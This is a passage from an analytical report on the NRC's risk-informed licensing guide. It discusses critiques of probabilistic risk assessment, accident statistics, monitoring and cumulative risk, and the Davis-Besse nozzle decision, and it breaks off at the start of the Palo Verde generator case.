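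That autumn, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) rejected most of these criticisms in a letter to the NRC's chairman, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*. It considered the raw counts of violations and design problems misleading because most had little effect on safety. In one study of design violations, about 8% had some safety significance in 1990 and about 1% in 1998. Inspection programs kept the effects of aging within what the PRAs assumed. Analysts had considered vessel failure and found its frequency negligible, at well below 5 in a million per year. Sister plants often had real differences in equipment and procedures.

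The answer on design errors is reasonable but not fully reassuring. The ACRS counted an error as significant if it could change the CDF by several in a million per year, which is more than the limit for a very small increase. If even 1% of several hundred errors a year are that serious, a few plants each year discover a flaw that affects risk more than many of the changes they ask the NRC to approve.

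The committee also conceded that PRAs needed quality standards, that many had a limited scope, that human error remained one of the largest uncertainties, and that the choice of analysts affects the results. It acknowledged that deficient PRAs existed, though it doubted that the NRC would rely on them. It thought the public should have better access to the models, since Lochbaum had to work from outdated summaries.

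The standard and peer reviews described above have since addressed part of the criticism. They should make it less likely that two teams get very different results for the same plant, but they are less effective against errors that every team shares.

### Whether anyone can know such a small number

Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, make a more basic objection, which would apply even to a carefully reviewed PRA. People trust engineers' claims about reliability largely because experience confirms them, as when an airline counts how often an engine fails. Reactors are too few and too varied for experience to confirm very low accident rates, so analysts must infer them from component tests and models of how the components interact.

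Small errors in those models may not matter for an ordinary machine, but Downer and Ramana argue that a claim of extreme reliability requires extreme confidence in every test, theory and assumption behind it. A reactor is also complex and has to last for decades, so errors have more chances to go unnoticed. The same gaps in knowledge affect the reactor itself, because its designers probably didn't guard against dangers that the analysts failed to foresee.

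Their main example is the AP1000, a Westinghouse design with a calculated CDF of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, or one core-damage accident in 2.4 million years. The design relies on a new emergency cooling system in which water flows by gravity from a tank on the roof and air circulates by convection. The system needs no electric pumps, but the industry had much less operating experience with it than with conventional cooling.

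A simple calculation shows how much the objection matters at that level. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AP1000 model has missed something serious and the true CDF is 10⁻⁴:

0.99 × (4.2 × 10⁻⁷) + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶

That small doubt more than triples the mean. For an older plant with a calculated CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same doubt raises the mean by only 1%. The argument is therefore strongest against very low estimates and weaker against the claim that a plant's CDF is below 10⁻⁴, which is modest enough to check partly against the world's accident record.

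### Calculated and observed accident rates

Wheatley and colleagues count five core-damage accidents at commercial power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Over about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, that is an average rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a similar record to compare the three to five accidents that occurred with the roughly one expected at a core damage frequency (CDF) of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

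How damaging this is depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. CDF is a rate per reactor, so the average should include all three Fukushima reactors. But one tsunami disabled all three, so a statistical test that treats them as independent accidents exaggerates the evidence. The table gives the chance of seeing at least the observed number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years if accidents occur independently at a given rate.

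| Accidents counted | Observed rate per year | Chance if true rate is 10⁻⁴ | Chance if true rate is 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2% | less than 1 in a million |
| Three (Fukushima as one) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 19% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two (Chernobyl also left out) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 44% | 1 in 100 |

All of these counts are hard to reconcile with a worldwide average of 10⁻⁵, though two or three accidents are quite compatible with an average of 10⁻⁴. The record is therefore strong evidence against the lowest estimates if they are meant to describe the world's reactors over their whole history, but it doesn't show that a typical American plant exceeds the guide's limit today.

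Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, used Bayesian statistics, which combine prior assumptions with the accident record, and concluded that the record rules out the industry's estimates at a very high confidence level. He found that this held for any reasonable assumption about how safety varied over time and between regions. He was anticipating the usual objection, that the record mixes very different reactors and periods. Chernobyl's design had little in common with an American light-water reactor, and plants everywhere made changes after Three Mile Island.

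Wheatley and colleagues got a more favorable result by using near misses as well as accidents. A near miss, or precursor, is an event that would have damaged the core if something else had also gone wrong. Analysts estimate the chance that each precursor would have become an accident, add up those chances, and divide by the reactor-years of operation. If 1,000 reactor-years produced four precursors with chances of 0.01, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001, the estimated CDF would be 0.015 ÷ 1,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Precursors provide far more data than a handful of meltdowns and can show changes over time.

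The estimate for American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. The researchers attributed the drop to new equipment and the lessons of the accident. They concluded that experience supports calculated CDFs below 10⁻⁴, and perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵ at plants with low external hazards and very good safety systems. Estimates for other regions were less precise. The estimate for Eastern Europe was about 5 × 10⁻⁴ even with Chernobyl excluded, although the researchers thought its plants had probably improved since.

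This is the best reply to the raw accident count, but it depends on PRA because analysts need a risk model to estimate how close each precursor came to an accident. A model that underestimates the remaining dangers makes the precursor look safer than it was. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare, extreme events. They also report that the NRC's models had failed to capture 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010, and regulators learned about those weaknesses because something went wrong at a plant.

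### Whether a difference is better known than a total

Many defenders of PRA accept that the total is doubtful and argue that the method is better at comparisons. Wheatley and colleagues think it is mainly useful for its relative figures, which help engineers choose between options. The guide relies on a similar idea. In Region III a licensee doesn't have to calculate the total CDF, and the NRC expects fewer modeling questions when a change affects only part of the model.

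The claim holds for errors that cancel when the analyst subtracts one run from the other. A difference also tends to have a smaller absolute error. Suppose a calculated total CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is too low by a factor of three, and a calculated ΔCDF of 2 × 10⁻⁷ is too low by a factor of ten. The errors are 10⁻⁴ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. But the limits for increases are also smaller, so the smaller error can still matter. In this example, the true total CDF is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the limit, and the true increase is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which puts the change in Region II.

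Sometimes the change in risk depends directly on the total risk. In the leak-test example, ΔLERF was proportional to the CDF. With a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵, moving from the original schedule to a fifteen-year interval added 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to LERF. With the worldwide observed rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, the same change would add 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is in Region I, although that rate probably overstates the risk at an American plant today.

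Suppose Wolf Creek and Callaway, the two plants with a Room 3101, both wanted to inspect the pipes there less often, and this doubled the chance of a flood. Each plant's ΔCDF would equal its existing core damage frequency from those floods. If Wolf Creek calculated 5 × 10⁻⁷ and Callaway calculated ten times that, the same change would fall in Region III at Wolf Creek and Region II at Callaway. Real differences between the plants might explain this, as the ACRS suggested about such differences in results generally. But a reviewer with only one of the applications would have no reason to suspect that the choice of model mattered so much.

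Inspection findings provide some direct evidence on how well differences in risk are known. When inspectors find a fault at a plant, the NRC and the licensee each calculate how much it raised the CDF. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, Devanney's polemic against the NRC's use of PRA, reports a 2015 comparison by Lochbaum of five serious findings. The two estimates differed by more than a factor of ten in every case, and in one the NRC's was 800 times higher. The sample is small, and the NRC classed these findings as serious partly because its own estimates were high, so they probably exaggerate the usual disagreement. The effect of an unexpected fault is also harder to estimate than that of a planned change. Still, disagreements this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that differences in risk are generally well known.

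Subtraction does not help when both runs omit a risk. For example, a change that made cooling less reliable in a spent fuel pool could have a ΔCDF of zero, because CDF covers only damage to fuel in the reactor.

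## Monitoring after approval and adding up successive changes

A licensee can't settle every doubt about its PRA before a change takes effect, so the guide's fifth principle requires it to monitor the plant afterwards. The licensee plans this monitoring in the third of the four steps. The NRC is most concerned about changes that affect a large class of equipment. If a plant tests all its motor-driven valves less often, an unexpected problem could raise the failure rate of every valve, and several could fail at once.

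### What a monitoring plan contains

The plan has to check the assumptions behind the approval. In the earlier generator example, the analyst assumed that less frequent overhauls would raise the chance of losing both generators from 0.002 to 0.0024. To check this, the licensee could record how often each generator fails to start, how long it is out of service, and whether any failures share a cause. The licensee also has to track these measures over time. The NRC wants them to "truly represent the potential for risk increase" and to reveal a decline long before it endangers the public. Monitoring can be lighter for less important equipment, but it has to include equipment outside the usual safety rules if the analysis shows that this equipment matters for risk.

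A plant cannot break a large pipe to test its pumps. When a plant cannot reproduce accident conditions, the NRC accepts the closest available evidence, such as how the generators performed during an actual grid failure, a test under similar conditions, regular measurements of battery voltage, or operators' performance in training exercises.

When important equipment fails or performs worse than expected, the licensee has to find the cause, correct it, and determine whether the problem was isolated. For instance, if one generator stops because of contaminated fuel, the other may be running on the same fuel. The guide does not specify a failure rate at which an approval lapses, so a licensee whose equipment performs poorly can try to fix it and keep the change.

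A licensee can introduce a change across the plant quickly if the uncertainty is low. If the uncertainty is higher and the change affects many kinds of equipment, the NRC expects the licensee to phase it in. For example, a plant with forty similar valves might start by testing ten of them less often. If the grease in those ten hardens between tests, the other thirty are still on the old schedule.

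Plants already collect much of the data they need for this monitoring under section 50.65 of the NRC's regulations, known as the Maintenance Rule. The rule requires a licensee to set performance goals for important equipment, compare the equipment's record with those goals, and take corrective action when it falls short. If the licensee can show that preventive maintenance keeps equipment working well, it can rely on that maintenance instead. The licensee must review the program at least every two years.

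The NRC allows a licensee to use Maintenance Rule monitoring for a risk-informed change if the monitoring is detailed enough. The data may cover a whole train, which is one of several parallel sets of equipment that can do the same job. If a train contains a pump and four valves, and the change concerns only the valves, a drop in pump failures could hide a rise in valve failures. In that case, the licensee would have to track the valves separately and show that its performance targets suit the new purpose.

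Licensees don't have to report the monitoring results to the NRC, although separate rules require them to report certain serious failures. They keep the results at the plant, where inspectors can examine them. The NRC may also see a summary when the licensee applies for another change. Until then, the NRC relies largely on the licensee to notice a bad trend and act on it, but the operator of Davis-Besse missed several warning signs of corrosion.

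### Why a higher failure rate can go unnoticed

The NRC tells reviewers that monitoring is especially important where uncertainty in the models or data could change the conclusion of the analysis. But safety equipment fails so rarely that operators can learn very little from counting failures at a single plant.

Suppose a plant has ten identical valves and tests each one monthly, for a total of 120 tests a year. If a valve fails once in 1,000 tests, the plant will see a failure about once in eight years:

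120 × 0.001 = 0.12 failures per year

If the failure rate doubles, the plant will have about one failure every four years. The chance of going five years without a failure is 55% at the original rate and 30% at the doubled rate, so five failure-free years are weak evidence that the rate has not changed.

The licensee could decide to investigate after a certain number of failures in five years. The table gives the chance of at least that many failures in that time.

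| Failures that trigger an investigation | Rate unchanged | Rate doubled | Rate ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45% | 70% | over 99% |
| Two | 12% | 34% | 98% |
| Three | 2% | 12% | 94% |

Monitoring therefore detects drastic declines well but often misses moderate ones. This plant would need roughly 75 years of data to detect a doubling of the failure rate about 80% of the time while keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5%. Over that period, it would expect 9 failures at the original rate and 18 at the doubled rate, and it could set the alarm threshold at 15.

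A doubling of the valves' failure rate can matter for the approval. If the analyst assumed that a change would make the valves fail 20% more often and calculated a ΔCDF of 8 × 10⁻⁷, a 100% rise would make the ΔCDF five times as large, or 4 × 10⁻⁶. That would put the change in Region II instead of Region III.

Pooling data from many plants helps a great deal. Fifty plants with the same valves would run 6,000 tests a year, with six failures expected, or twelve at the doubled rate. Eighteen months of their combined data would be as informative as 75 years of data from one plant.

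However, the pooled figure describes only an average plant. If the valves at one plant began to fail ten times as often, the yearly total would rise only from about six to seven, and nobody would notice. The pooled figure also can't show the effect of a change that few plants have made. If five of the fifty tested their valves less often and their failure rate doubled, the expected total would rise only to 6.6. Analysts would have to separate the plants by test schedule, which would leave them with little data again. The plants also have to count failures in the same way, even though identical valves may carry clean water at one plant and hot steam at another.

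Engineers can partly avoid the problem by measuring wear before anything fails. If a valve must close within 10 seconds and normally takes 6, a rise to 7 and then 8 is a useful warning. Finding the cause of a single failure can also be more informative than counting failures, because a mechanic who finds hardened grease in one of ten valves has a reason to check the other nine. But some equipment fails without warning, such as an electronic part that works perfectly in one test and is dead at the next.

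The containment leak test is a particularly hard case because the test is a form of monitoring, and the licensee is proposing to do it less often. A plant that tests once every fifteen years will run only a few tests in its lifetime, so it has to rely on visual inspections, local tests of valves and seals, and results from other plants.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a plant with a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ makes ten changes, each of which adds 9 × 10⁻⁷. Each change is in Region III, so the NRC can consider it without a calculation of total CDF. Together they add 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is near the top of Region II. If the licensee had asked for all ten at once, it would have had to show that total CDF was below 10⁻⁴. Two more such changes would put the combined increase in Region I.

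Changes can also interact, so that the total is more than the sum of the separate results. Suppose an accident begins once in 100 years, and the core is damaged only if both a valve and a pump fail:

0.01 per year × 0.001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year

Testing the valve less doubles its failure probability and adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the frequency. Testing the pump less has the same effect. Adding the two results gives 4 × 10⁻⁷, but both changes together quadruple the original frequency, so the real increase is 6 × 10⁻⁷.

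The PRA supporting a new request should reflect earlier changes. If the licensee has submitted changes for approval that are not yet in the model, the NRC expects the licensee to list them. The list should include each change's effect on CDF and LERF, any qualitative arguments and compensatory measures that supported the change, and a summary of the monitoring results. When a calculated result is close to a limit, the licensee should also describe the cumulative effect of previous changes and the trend in the plant's CDF and LERF.

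The NRC says the tracking is meant to help its staff follow trends and to help licensees show that they don't use PRA only to "systematically increase risk".

Updating the model is necessary for an accurate result, but it also resets the increase to zero. The choice of starting point mattered for the same reason in the leak-test example. For the series of changes above, the two ways of measuring give very different results:

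| | Increase measured from the updated PRA | Increase measured from the original plant |
|---|---|---|
| First change | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tenth change | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Twelfth change | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The earlier increases still count toward the total CDF. But this plant could make 55 such changes before its total reached 10⁻⁴, and even then a Region III request would not strictly require it to calculate the total.

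The NRC sets no numerical limit on the combined increase from separate requests. It only expects the decision process to track and consider that increase. Plants can also easily avoid having to provide the extra information on cumulative effects. A ΔCDF of 9 × 10⁻⁷ is close enough to the limit for a single request that reviewers would probably ask about earlier changes. Thirty changes of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would add ten times as much risk, but none of them would be very close to that limit.

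A trend in total CDF is also hard to interpret, because it combines changes to the plant with changes to the model. A model revision much smaller than the one at Watts Bar could hide the effect of ten relaxed requirements.

The list that accompanies an application covers only changes the licensee submitted for NRC approval. Changes the licensee made on its own authority are included in the risk figures only if someone adds them to the PRA. The number of these changes could grow if the NRC adopts the proposed paragraph 50.59(e).

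### Test intervals that licensees set themselves

One kind of program, which lets plants change how often they perform required tests, does have a numerical limit on the accumulated effect of its changes. Technical specifications traditionally fixed both the tests and their intervals. Many plants have since obtained license amendments that keep the tests in the technical specifications but move most of the intervals to a list the licensee controls. Limerick in Pennsylvania received approval for such a program in 2006.

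The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) wrote the method for changing the intervals, and the NRC approved it. Under NEI's *Risk-Informed Method for Control of Surveillance Frequencies* (2007), each change must add less than 10⁻⁶ to CDF and less than 10⁻⁷ to LERF. All the interval changes since a fixed starting point must together add less than 10⁻⁵ to CDF and less than 10⁻⁶ to LERF. The plant's total CDF and LERF must also be below the guide's usual limits. The analyst has to run the model with all the revised failure probabilities at once, so that the calculation includes interactions like the one between the valve and the pump.

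As with containment leaks, a valve fault stays hidden for half the test interval on average. If each of the ten valves above develops a fault at a rate of 0.012 per year, the chance that a valve is faulty when the plant needs it is roughly:

Monthly tests: 0.012 × (1/12) ÷ 2 = 0.0005

Quarterly tests: 0.012 × (1/4) ÷ 2 = 0.0015

The chance triples because faults go undetected for longer, but the plant still finds about 0.12 faulty valves a year because faults develop at the same rate. A licensee that counted only failures per year would see no difference.

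The spacing of the tests also matters. Suppose two of these valves back each other up, and the plant tests both quarterly. By NEI's formulas, the chance that both have separate faults is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ if workers test them together and 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ if they space the tests evenly. Common-cause failure is a much larger concern. If 3% of failures disable both valves, the chance that a common cause has disabled them is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ with evenly spaced tests and nearly twice that if workers test the valves together. A licensee that wants to stop spacing the tests therefore needs good evidence about common causes.

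Fewer tests can also make a plant safer, because testing wears equipment out, takes it out of service and can accidentally shut down the reactor. NEI lets licensees take these benefits into account.

Before approving a new interval, the analyst must repeat the calculation with the relevant failure rate tripled. This is probably the best protection against the statistical problem described above, because if the change still meets the limits, a doubling that monitoring can't detect shouldn't matter much. But the test is not binding, so a licensee could approve a change whose ΔCDF rises from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ with the higher failure rate, on qualitative grounds such as good experience with similar components.

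An Independent Decisionmaking Panel, made up of the plant's Maintenance Rule experts, a test coordinator and a specialist in the equipment, makes the decision. After approval, the licensee monitors the equipment and periodically reassesses the interval. If the equipment fails a test and the longer interval contributed to the failure, the panel must restore the earlier one. This procedure for reversing a change is clearer than the one in the general guide, but it applies only after a failure. NEI acknowledges that collecting statistically meaningful data can take several years.

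To lengthen the same interval again, the plant needs three successful tests in a row if the current interval is six months or less, and two if it is longer. This is a weak check, because even a component that fails one test in ten has an 81% chance of passing two in a row.

The cumulative limit has gaps too. The licensee can leave out changes it justified by qualitative argument alone, and changes for which a pessimistic estimate gave a ΔCDF below 10⁻⁷ and a ΔLERF below 10⁻⁸. After updating the PRA, it can also stop tracking individual changes that added less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ to CDF or 5 × 10⁻⁹ to LERF. A hundred changes of 4 × 10⁻⁸ would add 4 × 10⁻⁶ to CDF, or 40% of the cumulative limit, and the licensee could stop tracking all of them.

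The omitted risk may be small, because pessimistic estimates overstate the increase and some plants make few changes. The Callaway plant in Missouri, for example, received approval for its program in July 2011 and had lengthened only two intervals by December 2017. The exclusions are more worrying where many small changes affect the same type of equipment, because one unexpected problem could make all the estimates too low at once.

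The NRC checks these programs through inspections. Its inspectors review about 30 to 35 equipment tests a year at most sites, including tests after repairs. The NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026) advises them to consider tests whose intervals the licensee has changed. They look at the equipment's past performance, since licensees may lengthen an interval even if the equipment has failed before. They also watch for adjustments before a test that could hide the equipment's true condition. For example, if a mechanic lubricates a sticking valve just before testing it, the plant will record a success.

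The same instructions list the individual and cumulative risk limits, but the NRC does not require an in-depth review of the licensee's PRA evaluation. An inspector could therefore confirm that a plant calculated a cumulative increase of 8 × 10⁻⁶ without examining whether another reasonable model would give a result above 10⁻⁵.

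## Weighing the five principles together: Davis-Besse and Palo Verde

The NRC makes a single decision about a change, and it expects the change to meet all five principles, so no one analysis is enough for approval. A licensee can't make up for a badly weakened layer of defense with a tiny ΔCDF, or for a large increase in risk with good engineering. The guide has no formula for combining the principles, and NRC reviewers use their judgment to decide whether a change meets them all.

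Under the NRC's review plan, the branch with the most relevant technical expertise leads the review and can ask PRA specialists for help. The regional offices provide information on how well the plant's operators and managers perform, which a PRA mostly leaves out.

NRC managers become more involved as the calculated risk approaches a limit. For a borderline request, the NRC considers:

- the combined effect of earlier changes, and the trend in the plant's CDF and LERF
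- whether the change would make the plant harder to run or add to the operators' workload
- the plant's own circumstances, such as its location, inspection findings and past incidents
- how the benefit of the change compares with the added risk
- whether the licensee could achieve the same thing with a smaller increase in risk
- whether the licensee could reduce the plant's total risk, if that seems to be above the limits

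The question about a smaller increase is an extra demand, since the staff declined to weigh alternatives in the dispute over containment pressure. If a licensee wants six weeks to repair a generator, and renting another would halve the added risk, it should expect to explain why it isn't doing so.

### The postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a pressurized-water reactor in northwestern Ohio, owned at the time by FirstEnergy. Its reactor vessel has a steel lid 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid and hold the mechanisms that move the control rods. The water inside the vessel contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction.

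In 2001 inspectors found cracked nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. A crack along the length of a nozzle mostly causes leaks, but a crack around it is more dangerous because the pressure could blow the nozzle out and leave a hole 2 to 4 inches wide. That August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting longer. FirstEnergy would have had to shut Davis-Besse down for the inspection, so it asked to wait until a refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

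There was good reason to suspect a problem, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack.

Much of the public evidence about the decision comes from *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. For the review, three nuclear engineering professors analyzed the risk estimate. The NRC had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so its staff used Regulatory Guide 1.174. They reasoned that they could consider risk even if the plant was obeying the rules, because new information had made a known hazard look much more likely. They then asked whether running the plant past December without an inspection would satisfy the five principles.

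The NRC answered that question differently at different times:

| Principle | Staff view, September 2001 | Published explanation, December 2002 | Review with hindsight, February 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Met | Met: past inspections followed the engineering code | Not met: coolant had leaked for a long time |
| Defense in depth | Not met | Met: all three barriers were intact | Not met: poor maintenance had weakened it |
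| Safety margins | Not met | Met: the largest cracks seen elsewhere left enough margin | Not met: only a thin lining held the pressure |
| Small risk increase | Not met: risk near an unacceptable level and very uncertain | Met | Not met |
| Monitoring | Not met | Not relevant to such a short period | Not met |

The 2003 review used facts that nobody at the NRC knew in 2001, so it can't show that the staff misjudged the evidence they had. The first two columns are harder to reconcile. In September the staff thought the required inspections were too limited to assure defense in depth, margins or monitoring, because inspectors didn't have to remove the insulation that hid some of the nozzles. FirstEnergy did not inspect those nozzles before the NRC changed its position.

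In late November the NRC sent its commissioners a draft shutdown order and asked FirstEnergy whether it could offer anything to avoid one. The next day the company proposed three main compensatory measures. It would lower the operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out, and shut down by February 16 instead of March 31.

One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", since such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The staff did think the operator would help, but FirstEnergy planned to give the task to someone who also had other duties. The NRC learned this only after agreeing to the delay.

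At a meeting on November 28, Brian Sheron, the key decision-maker, asked the staff whether they could accept operation until February 16. Three people objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until then, and nobody did. But an engineer who lacks the evidence to call a plant safe may also lack the evidence to call it unsafe. Under the guide, a licensee has to justify its request, and the second question in effect moved that burden to the staff who had doubts.

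### The risk estimate

The staff's estimate had two parts: how often a nozzle would blow out, and how likely the accident was to damage the core.

0.02 per year × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

This is in Region I, at more than five times its lower boundary. It would have roughly doubled the plant's CDF, which was 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ in an NRC model. The total CDF would have been slightly above the guide's limit of 10⁻⁴.

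The NRC argued that the delay was still within the limits because the plant would run only seven more weeks, or 0.13 of a year. In a reply printed with GAO's report, the agency called the yearly figure an intermediate step. Multiplying it by 0.13 gives 7 × 10⁻⁶, which the staff rounded down to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC treated this as the average increase in CDF over the year, which falls in Region II. GAO replied that the guide's limits apply to the frequency itself, and that it had seen no evidence of the NRC's interpretation before February 2004.

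The NRC has a point, since seven weeks at a given frequency add much less risk than a year. But the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174 are for lasting changes, and averaging over a year can make almost any brief danger look small. For example, three and a half days at a CDF of 10⁻³ also average out to about 10⁻⁵. A companion guide on equipment repair times limited temporary increases to an added core-damage probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The NRC's rounded estimate was ten times that, but the agency called the limit irrelevant because it was meant to prevent very high risks lasting a few hours. That left the NRC without a suitable limit for a seven-week delay.

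The estimate was also very sensitive to the assumed frequency of a nozzle blowing out. The table uses a 0.0027 chance of core damage throughout.

| Source of the frequency | Nozzle blows out, per year | ΔCDF, per year | Added probability over seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | 0.0026 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| NRC before adjustment | 0.034 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NRC as used in November 2001 | 0.02 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
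| NRC in February 2003 | 0.03 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Before the adjustment, the increase was above 10⁻⁵ even by the NRC's preferred measure. An analyst then reduced the frequency from 0.034 to 0.02 to reflect a "best estimate" of how cracks grow. According to the consultants, this was the fullest explanation the NRC could give in 2004. The consultants had interviewed about a dozen people closely involved in the case, who variously attributed the frequency to a national laboratory, FirstEnergy and two contractors.

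The NRC did no uncertainty analysis, though it told the consultants that its results were accurate to within a factor of two or three. Even if that was right, the true seven-week figure could have been as high as 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high for Region II.

### The cavity in the lid

The reactor shut down in February 2002, and on March 7 FirstEnergy discovered a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid had eaten through the full 6 inches of carbon steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining, about 0.2 inches thick at that point, still held back the water. The lining wasn't designed to hold the pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

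The risk estimate had left out corrosion. The staff believed water leaking at 600°F would flash into steam and leave only dry, harmless crystals. In fact, some of the water can stay liquid as the rest boils off, which concentrates the acid in it. Industry tests published in 1998 had shown this kind of corrosion. An NRC official told the consultants that the agency had not considered the results because the research institute never formally submitted them. The institute said it hadn't submitted them because the NRC charged a fee.

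An NRC memo from December 1994 had concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, though the corrosion was expected to take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength. There were also signs of trouble at the plant. Boric acid kept clogging the air coolers, and workers once removed fifteen 5-gallon buckets of it. An engineer had shown the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of rust-colored streaks on the lid, but the inspector didn't recognize their significance, and headquarters apparently never consulted him about the decision.

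The company's calculation also left out the four nozzles at the center of the lid because an earlier analysis had found them not susceptible to cracks around the tube. The 2002 inspection found leaking cracks in three of those four, and one also had the dangerous kind of crack, which runs around the tube.

The NRC told GAO that any risk assessment assumes complete and accurate information from the licensee. Its staff understood that FirstEnergy had cleaned the lid, and the six similar plants had found only small dry deposits and no corrosion. These are fair points about the corrosion, since the clues were scattered, but they don't explain why the risk estimate included no allowance for error.

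The plant's actual danger is much harder to judge. An internal NRC memo in early 2003 cited calculations that the lining could have withstood twice the operating pressure and would have lasted at least another year. In later tests on a mock-up of the cavity, one lining burst at 2,700 pounds per square inch and another at 2,000, which is below the plant's operating pressure of 2,185. In early 2004 the NRC still had no estimate of the risk over the seven weeks that took the cavity into account. The consultants thought this risk had probably been unacceptably large.

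A rough calculation shows why. If the lining had a 5% chance of bursting during those seven weeks (an invented figure), and the chance of core damage after a burst was again 0.0027, the added probability of core damage would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 27 times the figure the NRC used.

### The Inspector General and the Commission

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, reported on the decision on December 30, 2002. The Commission's rebuttal, NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003), reproduces the five findings:

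1. A wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven the decision "in large part".
2. The staff had no scientific basis for the December 31 deadline and could not defend it when challenged.
3. The NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant.
4. The official who forwarded the draft shutdown order said he had never intended to issue it, because he lacked a regulatory basis.
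5. The staff did not fully understand the compensatory measures or document their reasons for accepting the delay.

The Commission accepted only the fifth finding, and only in part. It replied that the NRC had always allowed later inspections if a plant could justify them, that the staff had agreed unanimously, and that inspectors eventually found the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. It called criticism based on the corrosion "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

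The prediction about the cracks counts in the staff's favor. The unanimous agreement counts for less because it came only after the question had changed. The evidence on money is inconclusive. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to confirm or refute the first finding, though some staff described pressure from industry, Congress and the commissioners to keep plants running. The Inspector General's office stood by its report, but an official there told ENR, a construction trade magazine, that it had not accused the staff of sacrificing public safety.

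The third finding points to a conflict between the legal standard for a shutdown and the probability of a leak. The plant's license allowed no leaks through the pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles. The staff believed they couldn't order a shutdown for a violation without a known leak, and nobody could confirm a leak without shutting down. Yet data from similar plants suggested one or two new leaking nozzles since the last refueling, and FirstEnergy's estimates ranged from one to nine in total. If leaks occur independently, the chance of at least one is 63% when the average is one and 86% when the average is two. The plant was therefore probably violating its license, and the NRC's explanation that all three barriers were intact depended on the less likely case that no nozzle was leaking.

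The Commission said the draft order was based on a lack of reasonable assurance of safety, which does not require proof of a leak. If that is right, the legal obstacle was smaller than some officials involved believed.

### Whether the guide suited a shutdown decision

The guide assumes that the existing plant is acceptable and sets out how to judge whether a change would make it worse. At Davis-Besse, the condition of the existing plant was itself in doubt, which affects almost every step of that judgment. The reviewers had no trustworthy starting point for comparison, and monitoring could not reassure them because the company wanted to postpone the inspection that would have done so.

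Doubt also has opposite effects on the two decisions. If a licensee can't show that a change meets the principles, the NRC can refuse it and the old requirement stays in force, but if the NRC can't decide whether to order a shutdown, the plant keeps running. GAO noted that the guide did not cover what to do when a plant fails some of the principles, or whether any principle takes precedence. This gap is minor for a license change, because the NRC can refuse the change.

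GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions, including how much weight to give each factor. The NRC rejected the idea, arguing that its rules already cover the vast majority of cases and that senior managers should decide the rare unclear ones with advice from experts. Fixed weights would probably work badly in a case that nobody foresaw. But the NRC could have set a burden of proof without any weights, by requiring a plant that failed four principles to shut down unless the staff recorded what new evidence had changed their minds on each.

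The five questions themselves worked reasonably well. In September 2001, the staff used them to identify the inadequate inspections and the uncertain risk estimate without knowing about the corrosion. GAO did not necessarily fault the final decision, given what the NRC knew, but it criticized the agency for not rigorously applying the guide or recording its reasoning.

### The broken generator at Palo Verde

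Early on the morning of December 15, 2016, workers at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona started one of Unit 3's two emergency diesel generators for a routine test. A connecting rod and piston failed, and the engine threw out oil and metal debris (Lochbaum 2017, *Palo Verde*).

The plant's license allowed it to run for ten days with one generator out of service. The limit had been 72 hours until December 2006, when the NRC approved an application from the plant's owner, Arizona Public Service, to extend it (NRC, *Palo Verde, Units 1, 2, and 3*, 2006). The application, *Amendment to Technical Specifications 3.8.1, AC Sources*, used Regulatory Guide 1.174 and the companion guide on repair times.

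Ten days was far too short to rebuild the engine, so the company asked for more time in two steps.

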